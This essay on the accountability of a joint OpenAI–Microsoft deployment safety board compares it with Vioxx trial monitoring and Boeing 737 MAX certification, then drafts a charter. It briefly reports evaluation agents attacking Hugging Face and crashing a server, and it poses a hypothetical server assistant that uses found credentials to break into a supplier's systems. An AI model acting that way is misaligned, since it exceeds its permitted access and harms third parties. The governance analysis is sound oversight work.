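Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Its VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in patients with rheumatoid arthritis, mainly to test whether Vioxx caused less damage to the stomach and gut. The trial had a monitoring board of outside experts, and Merck's policy required board members to have no financial or emotional stake in the result.

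NPR reported that the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became the board's chair. A medical journal reported that he disclosed a family holding of about $70,000 as the trial was ending, and that he had received a two-year consulting contract two weeks before the end. Weinblatt told NPR that he had always exercised his "independent medical judgment" and believed he had followed the rules. A letter defending Merck in response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* also rejects the suggestion of a conflict.

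The public did not know about the shares or the contract during the trial or when its results came out, so readers of the results could not take them into account. Nobody has shown that either affected his decisions, and it would be unfair to assume so. But a sincere statement years later can't settle the matter, because people underestimate this kind of bias in themselves.

The board's expertise may have been a bigger problem than the chair's shares. The letter defending Merck lists the members as rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, and calls them a fitting choice for a study of stomach problems in arthritis patients. They suited the question Merck had asked, but the danger turned out to be in the heart, and the list includes no cardiologist. Heart attacks were about five times as common among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen. One possible explanation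 was that naproxen protected the heart and Vioxx did no harm. Critics pointed out that there was little evidence for this, and a cardiologist would have been well placed to say so early.

The board noticed the heart problems and, shortly before the trial ended, recommended that Merck carry out an analysis of serious cardiovascular events that was not in the original plan. The published article then left out three heart attacks, and the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* later issued an "Expression of Concern" about the omission.

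People involved disagree about who chose the cut-off date for heart problems. The 11 authors who did not work for Merck say that Merck chose it, and they give the date as 10 February 2000, about a month before the cut-off for stomach problems. But Schnitzer, a researcher who has run trials of all the major drugs in this class, says in Pharm Exec's *Thought Leader Scientific Expression* that the monitoring board chose it. A dated minute of the board's decision should settle this. The disagreement resembles the one over how many of GPT-4's three features the joint committee had approved.

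Having a regulator as well as a board did not lead to quick action either. Merck gave the VIGOR findings to the FDA in June 2000, but the drug's label did not change until April 2002. By then other trials were also producing evidence, and Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* describes an analysis that pooled their results. In data up to June 2001, patients on Vioxx had a 35% higher risk of a cardiovascular event or death, and by September 2004 the figure was 43%. A board that watches one trial can miss a pattern that becomes clear only across several. A joint board that considers each release separately has the same weakness, so it would need to regularly review what earlier models had done.

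At least one other Vioxx trial, protocol 078, had no monitoring board. In July 2001 Merck told the FDA that 29 of 1,067 patients taking Vioxx had died, compared with 17 of 1,075 taking a placebo. That count included only deaths during treatment, which made the danger look smaller than a full count did. VIGOR's board at least asked for the missing analysis, so a flawed board was probably better than none.

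Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and its board of directors then paid for an inquiry led by a former federal judge. The Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* reports that the inquiry took 20 months, cost about $21 million and concluded that management had "acted with integrity", though it criticised some of the company's promotion of the drug. The judge may have been right, but people who already distrusted Merck had little reason to be persuaded by an investigator it had paid.

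Joint boards have less evidence than any of these medical bodies. VIGOR's board could count heart attacks in two groups of similar patients who differed mainly in the drug they took. A released model usually has no comparison group, and someone who used it to plan a crime will not report it. Joint boards could still usefully copy monitoring committees, which meet repeatedly while patients are taking the drug. The DSB's published role ends with approval of a deployment. A cloud partner can see how customers use a model and can switch it off, so it could take part in a continuing review more easily than most outsiders.

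### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before anyone can sell the aircraft in the United States. It does not have enough staff to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some checks to manufacturers' employees. Boeing calls its delegated employees authorised representatives. They examine Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate checks this way, largely because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best.

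After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is hostile to both Boeing and the FAA, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews to draw on.

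Both 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from a single sensor, and in each crash that sensor was faulty. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety. If it had, the FAA would have paid closer attention to the software.

The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or dangerous for itself. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX (about 32%). By November 2016, four months before final approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 (about 87%). The committee concluded that the FAA had delegated some work it should have kept. The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned in 2012 that the delegation programme greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who did the delegated work.

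In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees in its delegated unit, and more than 520 took part. Of the authorised representatives who answered, 39% believed they had experienced "undue pressure", and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion from having two roles.

These figures measure how people felt, and someone can feel pressure without giving in to it. Employees with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% understood how to report undue pressure and that competition never took priority over safety. I find the 97% more worrying than reassuring, because if nearly everyone knew how to complain and so many still felt pressure, a reporting procedure was not enough to remove it.

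In June 2013, during certification of the 737 MAX, a representative agreed with a Boeing plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function called speed trim, partly to avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. A decade later, whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo needed review similarly depended on whether it counted as new. In both cases, people who wanted to move quickly had a reason to call a new product an extension of an old one.

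In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data, two of the main problems in the crashes. His colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly. No rule required him to report them to the FAA, and he did not. He had the expertise that VIGOR's board seems to have lacked, and he was right, but his concerns never reached anyone outside the company who could have acted on them.

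In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's own pilots also took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, a delay the pilot judged "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not have to tell the FAA about the result and did not do so. A joint board without a right to see every relevant test could be denied such results just as easily, however independent its members were.

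FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the factory that built the MAX, wrote three letters to the FAA about production problems. The agency took five months to arrange an interview with him, and did so only after members of Congress publicly pressed it. The committee found no evidence that those problems caused either crash, but the FAA could not have known that before it investigated.

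Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees whom manufacturers choose for this work, made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the agency. These changes addressed the main weaknesses the committee had found but left the employees on the manufacturers' payrolls, evidently because Congress thought the work still required Boeing engineers' knowledge of the aircraft.

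OpenAI and Microsoft could write a version of the duty to disclose into a contract, requiring staff to give the DSB any test result that bears on a release. They could also forbid managers from punishing a board member for a vote. But the government can now penalize a Boeing supervisor who interferes, while under a contract each company would have to discipline its own managers or wait for its partner to complain.

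A joint board has one advantage over Boeing's arrangement, because the Microsoft members who review OpenAI's work don't depend on OpenAI for their jobs. The nearest equivalent in aviation would be an airline that had ordered the MAX sharing the decision with Boeing. The airline's engineers would not have feared Boeing's managers, and the airline would have had a strong reason to avoid a crash, but it would also have wanted its aircraft delivered soon.

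An agreed standard did not prevent the MAX crashes. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. The crashes made the failure obvious, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second one. Harm from an AI model can be spread over many users, or involve a person who would have tried something similar anyway, so a bad approval by a joint board might take far longer to discover.

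## Who can hold a joint board to account

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress could question Boeing's managers in public and change the law if it found their answers inadequate. Nobody appears to have that kind of power over both companies behind the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

A board is accountable only if it must explain its decisions, someone is entitled to examine the explanations, and it faces consequences when they aren't good enough. A company that publishes a safety report nobody can question has only explained itself. A customer who cancels a contract after a failure imposes a consequence, but may never learn what the reviewers knew.

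A joint board makes it harder to hold either company to account. If OpenAI alone approves a harmful release, its directors can ask its chief executive why. But if a joint board approves it, OpenAI can reply that Microsoft tested the product, and Microsoft can reply that OpenAI built the model. Both replies may be true, and each company may have believed that the other was checking the part that failed.

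OpenAI's and Microsoft's directors could presumably question or replace their own company's members of the DSB, but they have no authority over the other company's members. If Microsoft's members cast the deciding votes, OpenAI's directors would hear the reasons second-hand, and relying on second-hand information served them badly in 2022 and 2023. The DSB also seems to be an arrangement between the two companies, not a separate legal entity. If so, nobody can sue or fine it, and any penalty has to fall on OpenAI, Microsoft or an individual.

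### OpenAI's advisory group and safety committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is the internal body closest to its release decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. The SAG can examine what a model's developers tell it, but because it only recommends safeguards, it has little power to impose consequences. Its members are also OpenAI leaders, so it can hardly hold OpenAI's leadership to account, let alone Microsoft's.

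The SAG's role also has a weak legal footing. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the newer document "watered-down" and lists what OpenAI left out, including the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also softened its promise to work with outside evaluators, writing only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

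Under California's law, OpenAI risks penalties only for breaking the weaker document, the framework, and it can bypass or weaken the SAG without doing so. In OpenAI's defence, a company would probably adopt fewer voluntary practices if it risked a fine for each one.

In November 2026 OpenAI divided its safety work into three stages. During research it contains models in isolated environments, during internal use it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for outside users it adds protections against misuse. The SAG and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) only "may" become involved in decisions to move a model to the next stage, so some of those decisions could be made without either. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued for requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run,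 in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The documentation would give an overseer something specific to examine long before the DSB's review.

The SSC has more power than the SAG. In September 2024 OpenAI named three members besides the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* restated this power in February 2025.

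Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, according to Not For Private Gain's account of the transcript. He also said that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not explained which models the SSC delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee found serious hazards or wanted missing paperwork. There is no comparable public evidence of the DSB delaying anything.

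The SSC can't fill the gap in the joint board's accountability, because its remit covers the safety practices of OpenAI's commercial company and its "controlled affiliates", and OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft. The SSC might be able to stop OpenAI from handing over a model, if the licence allows that, but it could not order Microsoft to withdraw a product. It could therefore do little about a repeat of the Bing test in India.

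The nonprofit may also lack the capacity to use its power. Its directors are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the commercial company's, testified that the commercial company is the part that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant this as a full account of the nonprofit's duties, but it's an odd description of a body that is supposed to be able to halt a release.

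The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test than a delayed launch. OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Nobody has established whether the SSC knew any of this at the time. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation, which is appropriate, but the committee can't use its power to stop a problem if it only learns about it afterwards.

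### The attorneys general's conditions

The SSC's present powers come partly from commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured from OpenAI in 2025. They were reviewing OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. That September they wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. According to MLex (2025), they warned that safe deployment would be "required and enforced by our respective offices". They let the restructuring go ahead the following month, after OpenAI had agreed to the commitments.

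One commitment addresses the conflict of interest by requiring the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Microsoft is one of the largest shareholders, so on paper OpenAI's directors may not consider how much a release would earn Microsoft. The rule does not bind Microsoft's directors or, as described, the employees who sit on a joint board.

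OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the commercial company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions, including the power to halt a release. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which actions need the committee's approval. If sharing a new model with Microsoft is one of them, the SSC has an indirect veto over many of Microsoft's products; otherwise it has far less influence over what the partnership releases.

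The attorneys general of California and Delaware can both demand some explanation from OpenAI. Its leaders must meet them regularly and publish a yearly report on the mission, and California's attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments* adds that Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of major governance changes. But Microsoft is not a party to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which is between the state and OpenAI's nonprofit parent. An attorney general could use the meetings to ask what OpenAI's members of the joint board did, but would need another legal route to question Microsoft's members.

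Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit could be independent of the company it controls. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for more detail on safeguards for that independence. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI added to both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a partial remedy, which requires that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the commercial board.

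Kolter was the first, and Paul Christiano appears to be the second, since the OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the commercial board when it announced his appointment in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since advised the US government on evaluating frontier models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Christiano's two roles conflict, and the Foundation disclosed this in a footnote to the announcement, which said that in his government job he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Recusing himself only from evaluations of OpenAI's models would not have been enough, because an SSC member who evaluated a rival's model for the government could learn things that OpenAI would like to know. But the wider recusal also means that the government loses one of its better-qualified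 people for the work it hired him to help with.

The footnote limits what Christiano does for the government but does not recuse him from anything at OpenAI, where he now helps oversee practices that grew partly out of his own research. Not recusing him there is probably right, since a committee needs members who understand the work, but it shows how much a declaration's value depends on what it covers. OpenAI and Microsoft have not published even such a footnote about the DSB's members.

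Christiano has also made himself easier to question by publishing his own risk estimates. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. If the SSC approves a much more capable system, people can ask him whether his estimate has changed and, if not, why he agreed.

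Fourteen months after the letter from the attorneys general, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta argued in the complaint of 16 November 2026 that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". He called it one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

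The press accounts describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which come from general law and not from the 2025 conditions. In his complaint, Bonta also treats OpenAI's safety promises as deceptive. If a company advertised a joint board's approval and the review turned out to be careless, a state could similarly argue that the advertisement misled the public.

### What nonprofit law expects of OpenAI's directors

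David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that nonprofit directors owe their organisation care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, Piedmont Exedra reports. Directors oversee the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it themselves. One of their most important tasks is choosing and judging the chief executive, whom they may dismiss for failing to advance the mission.

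Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer to assume that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. He said a board also can't accept a chief executive giving it incomplete or unreliable information.

This is a stricter test than asking whether anyone was hurt, and it suits a safety review. Directors who object to a skipped review only after it causes harm will be too late to prevent that harm, and they will learn nothing from the times when the company was lucky. The same reasoning applies to the test in India, where GPT-4 apparently did no great damage.

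Schizer's answer depended on Molo's version of events, though, and part of that version is doubtful. By other accounts, Mira Murati sent GPT-4 Turbo to the board despite what Altman had told her, in which case OpenAI did not release it without a review. Schizer's view of unreliable information would still cover the alleged false statement. Musk's side was also paying him $1,500 an hour, for a total of $300,000 to $375,000 by his own estimate. The fee doesn't make him wrong, and his description of directors' duties was fairly conventional.

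During cross-examination, Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, pressed Schizer on his ignorance of AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about AI to judge what a nonprofit board owes its mission. He is right about the duty to insist on honest information. But directors would need technical knowledge, or advice from someone who had it, to judge whether a review was any good. This makes the SSC's apparent lack of staff more worrying.

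These duties fall on the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft is a shareholder-owned company, so its directors have no charitable mission to uphold.

### Microsoft's own oversight

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework covers models that might help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act with a high degree of autonomy. In the first version, published in February 2025, staff assess a model's abilities before and after adding safeguards and write a recommendation, in which they must argue that the remaining risk is no more than medium and that the benefits outweigh it. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft also promised to pause development or deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce.

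In that version, Microsoft put the framework under its internal audit department and its board of directors, and let employees report concerns anonymously with protection from retaliation. A board committee that handles environmental, social and public policy questions also oversees the company's work on responsible AI.

All of this gives Microsoft's directors a way to question their own executives, and, unlike the SSC, they could have a Microsoft product withdrawn. But they oversee a very large company and may never hear about a particular release unless it has already gone wrong. Outsiders have fewer ways to hold Microsoft to account than they have with OpenAI. No attorney general has published conditions requiring Microsoft's directors to put safety before shareholders, and Microsoft has no separate nonprofit whose members can halt a launch.

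The framework's early tests may not apply to an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts unaltered, so the joint board may be where Microsoft was supposed to examine that model's most serious risks. If so, Microsoft's directors would be relying on a body they only half control.

### Outside evaluators and voluntary promises

Among outsiders, OpenAI's embedded assessors have the best view of its work. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months and will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect a model's bad intentions, according to thezvi. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, ITPro reports. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

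OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings on dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, subjects that rules for auditors usually cover. The assessors' main sanction is publicity. For instance, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers at least know the gap exists.

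Altman had promised "employee level" access, but Boise State Public Radio describes researchers' complaints that the pilot falls far short of it. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilot's focus limits its use for holding a joint board to account more than the access does, because this first phase concentrates on models during training and internal use, before a board that reviews deployment would normally see them. None of the four announced assignments covers the DSB, and Microsoft has taken on no duties under the programme.

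OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Microsoft is not on the list, so only the developer in the DSB partnership made these commitments. If Anthropic and Google formed a joint board, both partners would already have made them.

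Voluntary arrangements can still affect what developers do. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to let the US government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that OpenAI postponed the model's full public launch that month at the government's request and gave officials details of the few partners who received it early. OpenAI had no legal duty to comply, and presumably did so because it expects to need the government's goodwill. It also objected to making this level of government access permanent, and another administration might never make such requests.

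### What the AI laws require

Most AI statutes put their duties on whoever develops a model, and give a cloud partner that merely hosts it much less to do.

| Measure | Who has the duties | Status in November 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer that trained the model | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
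| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The provider that puts the model on the market | In force | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its safety measures under the EU's code of practice. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger. OpenAI's members of a joint board might well qualify. Microsoft's would be protected only if Microsoft itself counts as a frontier developer, which depends on the models it trains, not those it hosts.

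Under the EU's rules, a company that modifies another company's model heavily enough becomes a provider of the modified model. The European Commission's guideline puts the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model, the same fraction Microsoft uses in its framework. If Microsoft modifies an OpenAI model using less compute than that, OpenAI keeps the provider's duties for the model. Microsoft has separate duties for the finished product, but the heavier ones, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring, do not apply yet.

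None of these laws gives a joint board's approval any legal effect. A developer can't satisfy SB 53 by citing the DSB's approval, and a regulator doesn't have to wait for the DSB or defer to it. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework. OpenAI could commit in its framework not to release any model above a threshold without the joint board's consent, and ignoring the board might then break Californian law. OpenAI would not need Microsoft's permission to add this rule, though it would bind only OpenAI's releases.

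Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits, which SB 53 does not require. An auditor with a legal right to see a developer's records could compare what the developer had given the joint board with what the developer's staff knew. The auditor would still need a separate right to see Microsoft's evidence.

AB 1405, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Its duties would fall on the auditors and on neither company. An early version of SB 813, introduced the same year, went further than any of the other measures. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm. A board staffed by the developer and its largest investor would have been poorly suited to certify that developer, because a careless approval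 would have protected the people who gave it.

OpenAI has proposed wider duties in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which asks governments to make developers, the services that host models and the companies that offer them to users each secure the systems they control. Microsoft would fall into at least two of these groups. The proposal is about cybersecurity, so it would not make Microsoft answer for approving a model that was secure but dangerous in other ways. OpenAI would also benefit from sharing these duties, though that is no reason to think the proposal wrong.

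### A worked case

Suppose Microsoft sells an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that manages companies' servers. The DSB approved both the model and this use of it. A shipping company buys the assistant. The assistant can't finish a task, so it uses credentials it has found to break into a supplier's systems and shuts them down for a week. The supplier loses $30 million, and nobody is injured.

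| Who asks | Who has to answer | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| The shipping company | Microsoft, under its contract | Compensation up to the contract's limit, or a lost customer |
| The supplier | Whichever companies it sues | Damages |
| A state attorney general | Microsoft, OpenAI or both | Penalties, repayment of profits, court orders |
| The SSC | OpenAI's leadership | A halt to OpenAI's own release |
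| Microsoft's directors | Microsoft's executives | Withdrawal of the product, discipline |

The shipping company could most easily claim an explanation, and Microsoft would probably give it a technical account of the failure. Microsoft would not have to describe the DSB's reasoning unless the contract required it.

The supplier has lost the most and has no contract with Microsoft or OpenAI. It would have to sue, perhaps for negligence, and persuade a court that the companies should have foreseen the intrusion. Microsoft could argue that the model was at fault, OpenAI could argue that Microsoft gave the model too much access, and both could argue that the shipping company should have supervised it. A lawsuit is one of the few settings where blaming another company doesn't end the discussion, because a court can divide the blame among them. But a lawsuit may take years, and if the companies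 settle early, the public may learn nothing.

The board's approval could help either side. Microsoft and OpenAI could offer it as evidence of care, since experts from both companies had reviewed the product and found it acceptable. The supplier could ask for the board's file, and if tests in it had shown the assistant using credentials it found, the approval would be evidence that both companies knew of the danger and went ahead.

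An attorney general would probably have to rely on general consumer law, as in Florida's suit against OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages and repayment of profits. The suit names five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit Foundation, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, so a state can at least try to hold a company's leaders responsible as well as the company. The state would have to show an unfair or deceptive practice, because showing harm alone would not be enough.

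If a court found that Microsoft had misled 1,000 Florida customers about the assistant's safety and counted one violation per customer, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, or $10,000 per violation. Microsoft receives that much revenue from OpenAI in a little over two hours, at the rate of the quarter ending September 2026. Repaying profits or being ordered to stop selling the product would hurt Microsoft far more.

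SB 53 would probably add little, because the catastrophic risks it covers involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the supplier's loss is 3% of that damage threshold. OpenAI could still face a penalty if it had departed from its published framework. Microsoft would have no duty under the law for a model it had only hosted.

The SSC could ask OpenAI's leadership why the company's members on the joint board had voted yes, and could stop OpenAI from selling a similar assistant. It could not make Microsoft withdraw the assistant that caused the harm. Microsoft's directors could order the withdrawal, but had no power to compel OpenAI to explain what its engineers had known about the model. To get a full account of what happened, both groups would have to share their findings while their companies were preparing to blame each other in court.

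The board members who approved the release might have to testify if the supplier's case went far enough. Otherwise, nobody outside the two companies has a clear right to question them. The prospect of testimony also gives the companies reason to keep brief minutes, since a detailed record of the board's doubts would help anyone who later sued them.

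## Rules that would make a joint board credible

OpenAI and Microsoft could fix many known weaknesses in the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) by giving it a published charter. The twelve clauses below are a draft that another developer and cloud partner could adapt. The numbers of seats, days and dollars are only proposals. Schuett and colleagues think no single design suits every company, but they warn that rules that look like formalities, such as the number of members needed for a vote, can change how well a board works.

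### Which releases need approval

> 1. Neither company may let outsiders use a covered model, even in a small test, before the board approves it. A new feature, a cheaper version or a new use counts as a release if it lets the model do something the board has not reviewed. Both companies publish the capability thresholds. The outside members decide doubtful cases.

This clause would have covered Microsoft's Bing test in India, where people used GPT-4 without knowing it, as Madhyamam Online reports. It would also have settled the argument over GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI's lawyers would have had no say in whether the model needed review. When the board approves a live test, it should cap the number of users, make the company tell them what they are using, and name an employee who must read their complaints.

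Both companies change their products constantly, and they could fairly object that trivial cases would overwhelm the board. It would help to have a register where the companies describe each minor change in a sentence or two, with the outside members given three working days to request a full review. If the companies registered 300 changes a year and the outside members requested reviews of 4% of them, that would add one full review a month. A company might still describe a large change as a small one, as Boeing did with MCAS, so the board's staff should test a random sample of the registered changes.

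### Who sits on the board and who pays them

> 2. The board has two members from each company and five outside members, who do not work for, own shares in or do business with either company. An independent formation committee chooses the first five, and the outside members choose their successors. Each serves a single five-year term. Three of the other four outside members can remove a colleague for misconduct or incapacity, but never for how they voted.

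The audit committee research suggests that having a majority of outsiders matters more than excluding insiders entirely. On a board of nine, five outsiders would form a majority, and the four company members would bring knowledge that outsiders lack. Nine is slightly below the 10 to 20 members that Schuett and colleagues found on most AI ethics boards. They point out that one member's conflict of interest matters more on a small board, but a small board can meet at short notice.

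The first appointments need the most care. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, partly because of protests over two members. A formation committee with enough time and expertise might have prevented this. Limiting members to a single term removes their incentive to please whoever decides on renewals. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have this incentive because their three-year terms can be renewed twice.

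Outsiders may lack the expertise to judge a frontier model, so the charter could admit former employees of AI developers two years after they left and sold their shares. The five seats should also cover different hazards, because a board with many experts can still lack one it needs, as the Vioxx trial's monitoring board apparently lacked a cardiologist. At least two members should know how to test models, and others should know cybersecurity, biology and accident investigation.

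> 3. An irrevocable trust, which holds six years' funding in advance, pays the outside members and their staff. Each company chooses one trustee, those two choose three more, and the trustees fill later vacancies themselves.

The closest precedent is the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. Meta put in $130 million at first and later promised another $150 million, and the Oversight Board says the company can't take this money back. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) adds that the board would have its own staff and that the trust would handle its payroll and budget. This arrangement prevents Meta from cutting off the pay of someone who rules against it.

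Meta kept a good deal of control over the trust, though. Under the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta appoints the individual trustees and names their chair, who decides tied votes. It can tell any of them to resign at the end of a term without giving a reason, and can remove one mid-term if somebody has filed a complaint with law enforcement accusing that trustee of gross negligence, whether or not the accusation is true. No one can end or decline to renew a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. These powers may never have influenced a ruling, but a trustee who wants another term has a reason to keep Meta happy.

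The trust also protects only money that Meta has already paid. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) reports that the $150 million was meant to cover three years. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta later agreed to a $13 million top-up to help fund the board through 2028, even though the board had recently criticised the company. Still, a board that will soon need more money has a reason to be careful about criticising its funder. The draft therefore asks for six years of funding in advance and would have the companies top up the fund every year.

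Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. Meta's $150 million provided $50 million a year, and Microsoft gets about that much revenue from OpenAI in half a day. Outside members should work half-time for a fixed salary that doesn't depend on their decisions. Meta's trustees get $200,000 a year. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. That is enough for occasional advice but not for weeks of reading test results.

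A member with a personal stake in a release may answer questions about it but must leave before the vote. Neither company can waive this rule. The board publishes every declared conflict.

For company members, a personal stake would include a bonus tied to the launch or a job running the product, but not their employer's interest. Meta's trust deed lets Meta consent to a trustee's conflict of interest, which shows why the ban on waivers is necessary. The board would have only five outside members, so a couple of recusals could leave it unable to approve anything. The formation committee should therefore also appoint two alternates.

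### What the board can see

> 5. The outside members and their staff may use the model directly, order their own tests, read every test result and question any employee in private. The companies must give them a complete file 20 working days before a planned release. A named employee signs a two-page list of the worst results.

Direct access would let the board find some hazards that the companies' file leaves out. The signed list deals with a different tactic that Schuett and colleagues describe, in which a company hides important information in long documents.

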